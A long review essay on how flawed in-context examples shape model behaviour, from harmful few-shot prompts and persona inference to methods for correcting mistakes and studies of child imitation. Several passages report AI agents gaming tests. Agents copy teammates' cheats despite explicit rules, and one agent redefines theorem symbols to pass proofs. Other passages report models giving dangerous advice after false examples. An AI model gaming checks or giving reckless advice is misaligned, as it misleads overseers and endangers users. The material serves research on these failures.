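| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

With no examples, the grader objected to only one answer, a list of legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. Two false statements were enough to change Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour. After reading that red capes anger bulls and that people use only a small part of their brains, it advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

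In the two models tested with different numbers of examples, the rate of harmful answers was higher with 32 examples than with two. Larger models had a clearly higher rate than smaller ones in five of nine comparisons and a lower rate in one. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the rate. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time without reasoning and 15.9% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

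Mixing in true statements reduced the effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24.2% when every example was false and 1.6% when half were. If the rate had fallen in proportion to the share of false examples, it would have been about 12%.

Afonin and colleagues examined 264 pieces of models' written reasoning that led to harmful answers and found that 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. One question came from a novice who planned to try scuba gear in the ocean without taking a course. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro described the user as testing whether it would endorse misinformation, and wrote that safety warnings "would break the pattern". It answered, "Nothing bad will happen." On another attempt, it chose safety and listed the ways a diver can die.

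Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt, both of which models learn to do in training. They tested this by adding an instruction to prioritise one or the other. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 1.2% with the instruction to prioritise safety and rose to 41.2% with the instruction to adhere to the context. Grok 4's rate also fell with the safety instruction, but the context instruction made no difference. The test doesn't single out their explanation, because telling a model what the user wants should change its behaviour under almost any account.

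### Who would write such examples?

Another explanation is that a model treats the examples as evidence about who is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn from text to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. To predict what a model will learn from a reply y to a message x, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They mainly discuss training, but they cite evidence that examples in a prompt can also strengthen a model's internal representations of character traits.

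This would explain why narrow examples have broad effects. Someone who gives bad financial advice may be bad only at finance, or may be careless about everything. Suppose a model initially assigns the first possibility a probability of 80% and the second 20%. Examples of bad financial advice fit both equally well, so by Bayes' rule these probabilities stay the same however many examples the model is given. If the model imitates the adviser it has inferred, it will sometimes give bad medical advice too.

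The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes, a tendency called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. Without that context, the code suggested a malicious or careless author.

The kind of falsehood also mattered in experiments by Afonin and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 32.6% of the time after examples containing conspiracy theories, but 3.1% after logical absurdities such as "not all real numbers are real numbers". If the model were only continuing a pattern of wrong answers, the two should have had similar effects. The difference may be because a conspiracy theorist is a more plausible source of bad advice than someone who talks nonsense about numbers. But this would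 not easily explain why a Qwen model gave harmful answers after conspiracy theories and none after openly dangerous advice.

Other work shows that models can infer a character from examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o models learned facts about several invented chatbots, and were better at identifying what one of them does after reading examples of its behaviour. The belief-updating formula of Bigelow and colleagues also comes mainly from tests of this kind. They showed a small Llama model up to 128 examples of how someone with, for example, a psychopathic or narcissistic personality agrees or disagrees with statements. The model's answers to new statements switched to that personality quite suddenly. However, these examples showed the trait directly, so the model did not have to guess it from narrower behaviour.

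Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a representation of the inferred author inside a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity revealed the component that represented the speaker. Fine-tuning on bad examples normally led to broadly harmful answers at a rate of 27.7%. The rate was zero when Nadaf removed this component throughout fine-tuning, while removing a random component made no difference. Adding the component to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

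Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four fields also made the model more broadly harmful. The hypothesis predicts this, because an adviser who is bad only at finance would not give bad advice in four fields.

Some of Nadaf's other results count against the hypothesis. Insecure code produced harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material produced them more often, 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the opposite. Removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention does not show that the component carries only the broad bad behaviour. These results all come from one model.

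In prompts, too, insecure code is a problem for the hypothesis. Afonin and colleagues gave four models 64 examples of it, and none of the models gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They suspect that the format of the examples was too different from that of the questions. Qwen3 Max, for example, wrote a program when asked for help with a hangover. If they are right, a model's inference about an author affects its answers only when the new question looks enough like the examples.

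### Examples to continue or documents to read

Unlike the author of worked examples, the author of a quoted document is not the one who has to answer the next question. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this difference by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, either as worked examples or as documents to consult. The rate of harmful answers to other questions was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with worked examples, and stayed below 1% with documents. The examples also became harmless when they kept their question-and-answer layout but were labelled as bad examples or as other people's cases.

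The documents became dangerous when the prompt told the model to continue their style and attitude, and the rate then rose from zero to 68%.

These results fit the author hypothesis if the model is making inferences about the character who is about to speak. They also fit the simpler idea that a model continues a pattern when prompted to. The effect is not universal, since Liu and colleagues found no difference between worked examples and documents in several other current models.

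### Correct examples that suggest a wrong rule

A model can also draw a false conclusion from correct examples. Qiu and colleagues took film reviews such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", changed "can" to "can't", and changed the label from "positive" to "negative". The labels were still correct, and each example included an instruction to judge the sentiment.

The table shows accuracy with 32 examples. As a control, the researchers replaced the reviews in the examples with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east.

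| Reviews to be labelled | Examples | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 96.4% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary reviews | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Altered reviews | 56.9% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Neutral facts | 85.6% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Altered | Ordinary reviews | 48.0% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| Altered | Altered reviews | 88.7% | 85.6% | 95.8% |

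With the altered examples, the two smaller models did far worse on ordinary reviews than with no examples. The neutral facts lowered performance less, so losing track of the task does not fully explain the drop.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models took reversal to be part of the rule. An example that pairs "wonderful" with "negative" is correct because of "can't", but it also fits the cruder rule that praise gets a negative label. That rule fails on ordinary reviews and works on altered ones, which matches the results for the smaller Llama models. Concluding from one wrong sum that totals ending in 9 should be rounded up to the next ten is the same kind of error.

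This explanation doesn't fit every result. The altered examples also made two models with about two billion weights, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, worse at labelling the altered reviews, where following the cruder rule would have helped. On difficult word problems, the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the examples. The worked solutions didn't use those numbers, so the model should have learned to ignore them. In these cases, the examples may have distracted the models rather than led them to infer the wrong intention.

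### A teammate's cheat

Most of these results could be explained either by the model making inferences about the writer or by its tendency to continue what is in the prompt. Vaid (2026) reports experiments that can help separate these explanations in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so the only way to pass was to write code that produced that answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs, with a label showing whether each had been accepted.

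Labelling a cheat as rejected should lead agents to avoid it if they try to work out what is wanted, but should make no difference if they only copy. The table combines results from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and nothing about how programs get accepted | 6% |
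| No cheat, but a statement that programs passing the visible tests are accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat with no label and no such statement | 64% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed and penalised after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |

The labels affected how often agents cheated, which plain copying can't explain. But most agents also cheated after seeing a cheat labelled as rejected, which an agent trying to do what was wanted should not have done. Roughly, seeing the cheat accounts for the rise in cheating from 6% to 64%, and the sign of approval accounts for the rise from 64% to 96%.

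Vaid suggests a second explanation alongside permission, which is that the cheat showed agents how to pass. Honest programs always failed a visible test, and agents could run the tests, so they could see that the forbidden method worked whatever the label said. Every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code, so they copied the method rather than the text.

Even a cheat with no label may suggest that cheating is allowed. Vaid measured this inside a small Llama model, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it may cheat. An accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. What teammates do is evidence of what a team tolerates, so the experiments cannot completely separate copying from inference.

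In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. On its own, this is weak evidence that rejected cheats spread, because 33% of agents in teams that knew how acceptance worked cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. It is more convincing that 68% cheated after an audit had reversed the acceptance of earlier cheats.

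Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

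Something similar happened among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. It is uncertain how much such sharing contributes to cheating outside controlled experiments. In another incident, agents passed exploits to one another on a message board, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

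### When more inference makes matters worse

A model that only copied its examples would give bad financial advice after bad financial examples, but its answers to medical questions would not change. Inference can do more damage than copying when all the examples come from one field and share the same flaw, because they don't show whether the flaw is limited to that field. Inference is less dangerous when some of the examples are good, as the sharp fall in Gemini 3 Pro's rate suggests.

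Inferring intent also does harm when a model gives weak evidence more weight than strong evidence. The rule against cheating came directly from whoever set the task, while the acceptance label showed only that a program had passed some tests, one of which was wrong. Agents that took the label as permission to cheat had reasoned about what was wanted and reached a worse answer than if they had just followed the rule.

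Even a sound inference can lead to a bad answer if the model uses it to predict the next reply instead of choosing a good one. In one of Afonin's test questions, the user's nephew has eaten peanuts and says his throat feels weird. Suppose a model has been shown 16 absurd answers and infers a 90% chance that the user wants another. Say a serious answer does 1 unit of harm if the user was joking, and a joke does 1,000 if the question is real. The expected harm is 0.9 for the serious answer and 100 for the joke, so the model should tell the user to get help. A model that predicts the most likely reply will make the joke, and a more certain inference about what the user wants will not prevent this.

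## What makes a model correct the mistakes in its context?

A model may behave better when its prompt is flawed if it has to produce the right answer or the most rewarding action instead of the most likely next reply. Researchers have tried to get models to do this by rewording prompts and by changing what they train models to produce.

### Putting the correction in the prompt

One way to stop a model from copying a mistake is to show it the correction too. Suppose a bag holds 20 cookies, a box holds four bags, and each cookie has 20 calories. A box then has 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 calories. A hasty solver might find that a bag has 400 calories but then divide by four instead of multiplying, and answer 100.

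Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight worked problems. The first kind gave only correct solutions. The second gave an incorrect solution, marked as incorrect, and then the correct one. The third also explained the error. Researchers had widely assumed that models need such explanations to learn from incorrect solutions. The study covered seven models and four collections of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions.

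The second kind of prompt usually did best, beating correct solutions alone in 85% of comparisons and the version with explanations in 88%. The table gives its average advantage in percentage points.

| What the model had to do | Advantage over correct solutions alone | Advantage over the version with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a new problem | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Repair an incorrect solution | 4.4 | 2.2 |
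| Judge whether a solution is correct | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The published version, *No Need for Explanations* (2025), suggests that explanations constrain the model too much.

Adding incorrect solutions also makes a prompt longer, which could help by itself. To test this, Alazraki and colleagues gave the models 14 correct solutions instead of eight, making the prompts about as long as those with incorrect solutions. The prompts with incorrect solutions still did better in more than 80% of the comparisons. When the models solved new problems, though, much of the benefit came from the longer prompts. Nearly half of the total gain on new problems came from two versions of one model, Command R+, on school arithmetic. The older version scored 69.7% with eight correct solutions, 77.2% with 14, and 79.9% with eight correct solutions plus incorrect ones. The newer version scored 75.6%, 85.2% and 86.3% respectively.

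The models could also explain errors without having seen an explanation. Four experts rated the explanations that the models wrote when judging solutions, on a scale of 0 (poor), 1 (fair) and 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 when the context contained only correct solutions, 0.98 when it contained pairs of incorrect and correct solutions, and 1.01 when the pairs came with explanations. Adding explanations to the pairs therefore made little difference, and the ratings were only about fair in both cases.

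### Why corrections can also do harm

In another study from the same year, including corrections in the prompt made models worse at classifying text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tested four models with six to eight billion weights on 17 classification datasets. Each prompt contained eight examples, each with a text, the model's first predicted label, and the correct label. The prompt ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to give the correct label.

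The researchers varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. The prompts did as well as ordinary ones when no predictions were wrong, but significantly worse when a quarter or more were, and the loss grew with the number of corrections. Ordinary prompts containing the same texts with only their correct labels did about as well as usual, so the difficulty of the examples didn't cause the loss. A few preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results, so the models' small size probably didn't cause it either.

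Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models, but a model could get the same result by following the pattern in the corrections too closely. If all eight examples show a prediction followed by a different label, the obvious pattern is that the prediction is always wrong. If there are two labels and the model's first prediction is right 80% of the time, a model that follows this pattern will change every prediction, and its accuracy will fall to 20%. In the repair task of Alazraki and colleagues, every solution the model received was incorrect, so always changing it would not have lowered accuracy.

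The two studies also differ in how much a model can learn from a mistake. An incorrect solution shows a line of reasoning and where it fails. When there are only two labels, a wrong label adds no information, because knowing that "negative" is correct already rules out "positive". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that corrections might help more in tasks with several steps. Neither study tests these explanations directly, but both suggest that the share of mistakes among the examples should resemble the share the model will encounter. Otherwise, the model may learn to expect mistakes everywhere.

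### Warnings without corrections

Often nobody knows the right answers, so a writer can only warn that some of the examples may be wrong. Even this warning should matter to an ideal learner, because odd answers are weaker evidence of an odd rule when they come from a careless writer. Among language models, general warnings helped Codex only a little and the models of Kossen and colleagues only at first, but labelling harmful answers as bad examples stopped them from having a harmful effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike a general warning, that label made clear which examples were bad.

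*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings attached to individual examples. The researchers replaced up to half of the labels in their example collections with wrong ones and built prompts of ten examples. A separate classifier then estimated how likely each label was to be correct, and the researchers wrote "high" or "low" confidence beside it.

With half of the labels wrong, these marks raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 51.5% to 58.3% at recognising paraphrases and from 31.8% to 35.9% at rating film reviews on a five-point scale. Its accuracy at detecting hate speech fell from 47.4% to 46.8%. The marks were unreliable: on the film reviews, the classifier behind them chose the right rating only about half the time. The experiment therefore does not show how much a model would gain from accurate warnings.

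Correcting the labels before the model saw them worked much better. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to read all ten examples together and output corrected labels, so the larger model, GPT-Neo, did not have to identify the wrong labels itself. With these corrections, GPT-Neo recognised paraphrases with 76.2% accuracy when half of the original labels were wrong, close to its 78.4% when none were. Training the small model required reliable labels for a set of examples a tenth the size of the full training set.

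### Rewarding the right answer

Training can change how a model handles an unmarked mistake in its context. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model receives a reward if its final answer is right. Nam and colleagues, who measured how much a wrong answer in a conversation lowers models' performance, also tried a version in which the training prompts contained wrong answers, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. The model still received a reward only for the right answer, so it got none for repeating the planted one.

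They trained three models with two to four billion weights, once on school science questions and once on questions about what people in a story think and feel. They then tested the models on those two subjects and on four other sets of questions, with wrong answers planted in the prompts. Nam and colleagues report that scores were 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the mistakes were in earlier replies, and 60% higher when they came from the user. In absolute terms, the average score rose from about 41% to 56% in the first case and from 33% to 52% in the second. (The first pair of figures works out at 38% rather than 43%.)

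The results behind these averages vary widely. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made one model, Qwen2.5, far more vulnerable to a user's wrong suggestion, cutting its score on school science from 72% to 14%. This makes the 92% it reached with planted errors look like an even bigger improvement. The most capable of the three, Qwen3, gained about 20 points on social questions but nothing on science and general knowledge. Practice at resisting mistakes on easy questions also hardly helped it on graduate-level science. With three wrong replies in the prompt, it answered 18% of those questions correctly after the new training and 16% after the ordinary kind, compared with 45% when there were no wrong replies.

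Every planted answer in the tests was wrong, so a model could do well by ruling out whatever answer it found in the prompt. Such a model would also reject good suggestions. Gemma 2, the smallest model, may have learned something like this. After the new training, it answered 14% of the graduate-level questions correctly with a clean prompt and 34% with three wrong replies in the prompt. Guessing among the three options other than the planted one would give 33%. The two Qwen models did worse with wrong replies than without, so they show no sign of this shortcut. Including some correct suggestions in the tests would show whether a model weighs a suggestion or simply avoids it.

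### Practising on artificial mistakes

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate many attempts. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce prepared text, takes less, and it has worked for a similar problem in driving. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) describes a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving. On a real road, it drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because nothing in its training showed it how to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back to the centre.

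Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent with three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles, both in written steps. Four fifths of the training solutions were entirely correct. In the rest, the researchers replaced between one and four correct steps with a sequence of three:

1. a wrong step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, where the solver has carried a digit that should not be carried
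2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step, 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252

The models learned to produce the second and third of these. The training loss left out the incorrect step so that the models would not learn to make mistakes.

The method improved accuracy only a little. Accuracy at multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. At Sudoku, two models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models solutions that broke off just after an error and checked whether they detected it. Some of the errors were artificial, and others were real errors made by a matching model trained on the same problems with no mistakes in them.

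| Model and task | Artificial errors noticed | Genuine errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Noticing an error was not enough to fix it. On multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-Math corrected 99% of the artificial errors but only 40% of the genuine ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original wrong step.

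Wu and colleagues modelled their artificial errors on real ones, so a lack of realism is an unlikely explanation. For each of 100 genuine multiplication errors per model, they generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step, and the exact genuine error appeared among them at least 95% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Math, the error generator gave the genuine error a probability above 15% in 70% of cases.

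The artificial errors were placed at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so the wrong results stood out from what the model would have written itself. The model's genuine errors are often systematic, so repeating the calculation is likely to give the same wrong result. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find, and the models still missed most of the genuine errors in Sudoku.

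Nam and colleagues found the same limit. When Qwen3 made three successive attempts at the graduate-level questions, with only its own earlier answers in context, it scored 54% after training with planted errors, 53% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 54% with no extra training. Gemma 2 did benefit, scoring 35% instead of 27%. Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works better than their method because it lets a model learn from its own errors, but they did not compare the two experimentally. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that where the mistakes in the context come from may matter more than whether the training is reinforcement learning or supervised.

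The more encouraging findings, those on planted errors, are the relevant ones for flawed examples written by a person, because another person's errors are more like planted errors than like the model's own. Correcting mistakes is harder for an agent that reads its own earlier work. Both studies, however, trained models on mistakes about the question they were answering, not on worked examples of other problems, so it is uncertain whether such training would help a model when a prompt shows "12, 7 gives 20" before a new sum.

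### Poor behaviour in, best action out

Training of this kind has gone furthest with models that choose actions. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. Its context is a record D of somebody's behaviour in a task, and each entry in the record gives a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. The behaviour may be completely random. For training, the researchers generate many tasks, pick a situation s in each one, and work out the best action there, a*. The model M then learns to minimise

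L = −log M(a* | s, D)

which is small when the model gives the best action a high probability. In-context behavioural cloning uses the same formula with the recorded action in place of a*.

Training a model to predict the best action, rather than the player's next action, makes a large difference. Suppose a game has a red button and a green one, and the record shows a player pressing red nine times for no reward and green once for a point. A model that has learned to predict the player's next action will press red about 90% of the time, while one that has learned to name the best action in many such games will press green.

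Lee and colleagues tested DPT in the Dark Room, a simulated 10-by-10 grid with a goal at an unknown location. The model scores a point for each step it spends at the goal. They trained it on 80 goal locations and tested it on 20 new ones. When its context contained only random wandering, which had scored an average of 1.1 points, DPT scored 61.5 with no change to its weights. If the wandering had crossed the goal, DPT went straight there.

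Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method, was less successful with random records. It trains a model to predict each next action in the histories of learners that gradually improve. The model therefore learns to do somewhat better than the behaviour in its context, but not necessarily to take the best action immediately.

### What DPT infers

A perfectly trained DPT follows Bayes' rule. Its probability for an action is an average over all the tasks it might be facing:

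M(a | s, D) = Σ P(task | D) × P(a is best in s | task)

Choosing at random with these probabilities is equivalent to guessing a task in proportion to how well it fits the record, then acting as well as possible in that task. Lee and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Real models fall short of this assumption, as Chen and colleagues found with Transformers trained to choose among options with unknown payoffs.

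The probability of each task depends on the rewards and on what happened after each action:

P(task | D) ∝ P(task) × Π P(reward, next situation | situation, action, task)

The formula takes a product over the entries in the record and has no term for how likely the player was to choose each action. That term drops out when the player knows nothing about the task beyond what the record shows, because the choices then carry no extra information about the task. So DPT infers the goal from the rewards that the player's actions produced, without inferring what the player was trying to do.

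Experts are different because they already know the task, so their choices are evidence about it. Lee and colleagues trained a second version of DPT for a simpler problem, choosing among five options with random payoffs. Its training records included varying amounts of expert behaviour, and it did better than the original when expert choices made up much of a new record. How much a model relies on a demonstrator's choices thus depends on the demonstrators in its training data.

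A prompt for a language model rarely includes rewards. To give the same help, the addition prompt would need a tick or a cross beside each sum. Even that might not be enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2024 study by Monea and colleagues in which language models struggled to improve from right-or-wrong marks alone.

### When nobody knows the best action

Training DPT requires the best action for every training example. This is easy to compute in a small grid, but a company with years of records from ordinary users usually can't compute it. Lee and colleagues found that good but imperfect actions from a separately trained agent worked about as well as the true best actions, though this still requires training such an agent for every task.

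Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, do without best actions altogether. Their Decision Importance Transformer, or DIT, learns to predict the recorded actions, as a clone would, but gives more weight to the good ones:

L = −Σ exp(A(s, a) / η) × log M(a | s, D)

The *advantage* A of an action is how much more reward it leads to than the demonstrator would get on average from the same situation. The setting η controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

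Suppose a demonstrator turns left 80% of the time, with an advantage of −0.5, and right 20% of the time, with an advantage of 2. An ordinary clone will also turn right 20% of the time. If η is 1, each left turn has a weight of e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 and each right turn a weight of e² ≈ 7.39. The model then learns to turn right with probability

(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 75%

The figure is 29% with η at 5 and 97% with η at 0.5. A low η departs further from the demonstrator, which is useful if the demonstrator is poor but risky if the advantage estimates are unreliable.

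Those estimates are difficult to make because there may be only a few recordings of each task, so Dong and colleagues train two further models on recordings from all the tasks. One predicts the total future reward from the situation alone, and the other predicts it from the situation and the action. The advantage is the second prediction minus the first. DIT therefore still needs a record of rewards, though not of the right actions.

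In the Dark Room, the behaviour in the training data earned less than 30% of the reward for ideal behaviour. DIT still performed about as well as DPT, which learned from the best actions. The same model without the weights did poorly when it had to explore new rooms. DIT also beat the unweighted version in two simulated control tasks, moving a robot hand to a target and keeping a running robot at a set speed. It was further behind DPT in the robot hand task.

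Weighting cannot favour a good action that is missing from the training data. In the Dark Room, Dong and colleagues included some ideal actions among the random ones, and they acknowledge that DIT would be very unlikely to find near-ideal behaviour from random recordings alone. DPT can learn from random behaviour because its training supplies the best action separately. Few of the language-model studies report success with seriously flawed behaviour. Both DIT and DPT have succeeded with it, but in simulated tasks where a computer records an exact reward after every step.

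### Putting the intent into words

A person who shows a robot how to pack a bag provides no such rewards. Another option is to have a language model describe what the person was trying to do and let the robot act on that description. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) takes this approach. In one of its examples, somebody carries a cup of coffee around a laptop instead of over it. A robot could conclude that it should keep away from laptops, when the person meant that it should keep liquids away from anything water would damage.

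GIFT first learns a reward function from the demonstrations by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This function is a weighted sum of measurements, such as the distance between the robot's hand and each object. A language model, GPT-4o, then receives the person's demonstrations and reference movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the target. Both are given as lists of measurements, with a description of what each measurement means. From these, GPT-4o states the intent that explains the difference between the demonstrations and the reference movements. Comparison with the shortest path helps because it shows where the person left the direct route.

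When the robot meets new objects, GPT-4o decides whether each one matters to the stated intent. If it does, the robot treats it like the object that played the same part in the demonstrations, and if not, the robot treats it as irrelevant. In formal terms, the robot scores a new movement ξ with the old reward function R:

score(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

where f replaces the new objects with familiar ones and leaves the movement itself unchanged.

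If the person packed a paintbrush and the stated intent is to pack art supplies, GIFT will treat modelling clay like the paintbrush. A system that matches objects by appearance might choose a dish scrubber instead, and one that matches them by similar words might choose a toothbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT chose between movements more accurately than systems based on either kind of similarity. It also worked on a real robot arm.

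According to Armstrong and Mindermann, no learner can get assumptions about likely human goals from behaviour alone. The language model in effect supplies them. But Amin and colleagues designed GIFT for ambiguous demonstrations, and their tests vary the objects and layouts, not the demonstrator's skill. In the coffee example, the coffee went around the laptop as the person intended, and only the reason was unclear.

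Flawed demonstrations could distort both the intent GPT-4o states and the reward function. If a slow joystick makes everyone swing wide of the target, that swing will be part of how their demonstrations differ from the shortest path. GPT-4o might identify it as clumsiness or wrongly attribute a purpose to it. Even if the stated intent is right, the robot uses it only to decide which objects matter. The reward function still comes from the original demonstrations, so any preference for wide swings learned from them would remain.

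## When is it right to copy an example exactly?

A learner that corrects other people's mistakes will sometimes change things that were right. Before reaching inside a computer, a technician may touch a bare metal part of it to discharge static electricity that could ruin the circuits. A trainee who took this for fidgeting, because it does nothing for the repair, might skip it and leave the circuits unprotected. Similarly, a programmer may misspell a name on purpose because other software expects that spelling. A robot that ignores a handle it is required to use makes the same kind of mistake as the trainee, so Huang and colleagues check whether a method preserves the order and contact that a teacher prescribed, as well as the result.

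A learner new to a job can't always tell which parts of a demonstration are required and which are accidental. Young children are often in this position, and psychologists have studied what they copy and what they correct.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. Forty children saw five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull and a cylinder that could hold a string of beads. Some children watched the adult succeed three times with each object. Others watched the adult fail three times, as a hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult gave no sign of disappointment. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

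| What the children saw | Trials in which they did the intended act |
|---|---|
| Three successes | 38 of 50 |
| Three failures | 40 of 50 |
| The adult handling the object in some other way | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

Children who had never seen the dumbbell come apart pulled it apart almost as often as those who had. The failures looked like slips because the adult missed in a different direction each time. For example, when trying to push a button with a stick, the adult missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. The button lay between the misses, just as the goal lay between the overshoots and undershoots that Grollman and Billard's robot learned from.

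Toddlers of the same age also copied acts that had no purpose. For the group in the third row of the table, the adult did arbitrary things such as dropping the beads beside the cylinder. Nine of these ten children copied at least one of the acts, compared with two of the other 30. The result suggests that toddlers correct an act that looks like a failure and copy one that looks complete, though Meltzoff had not designed the study to test this.

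Children might also finish a failed act without thinking about the adult. Seeing beads touch the rim of a cylinder could be enough to suggest putting them inside. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this with demonstrations that contained no attempt. In one, a screen hid the adult's hands, and the children saw only how the objects looked before and after. In another, they saw the relevant parts next to each other. Over 20 seconds, these children did the intended act as often as children who had watched an adult try and fail.

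Knowledge of objects may therefore explain much of Meltzoff's result, but it doesn't easily explain his second experiment. Sixty children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers pull on the ends of the dumbbell and slip off without separating it. The movements were nearly the same, but 60% of the children who had watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. However, this test used only one object, and a person differs from a mechanical device in other ways besides having intentions.

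### Did the demonstrator have a choice?

*Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, revisits a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király. In that experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by bending forward and pressing it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants later tried it with their own heads, compared with 21% when she was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself.

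The original explanation was that infants consider why the adult acted as she did. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, she presumably has a reason. If her hands are full, she has no alternative, so an infant with free hands can ignore the odd method. This reasoning is sound whether or not infants follow it, because an act that circumstances would have forced anyway is no evidence that the task requires it.

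Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that an adult wrapped in a blanket simply distracts infants. They repeated the experiment and added two conditions. In one, the adult wore the blanket from the start of a five-minute warm-up, giving the infants time to get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but two red smiling faces stood on the table. The results table compares these findings with those of Király and colleagues, who varied whether the adult looked at and spoke to the infant.

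| Experiment | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were full |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2002) | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert, same conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert, with smiling faces on the table | 53% | Not tested |
| Beisert, infants used to the blanket | Not tested | 73% |
| Király, adult addressed the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Király, adult ignored the infant | 29% | 44% |

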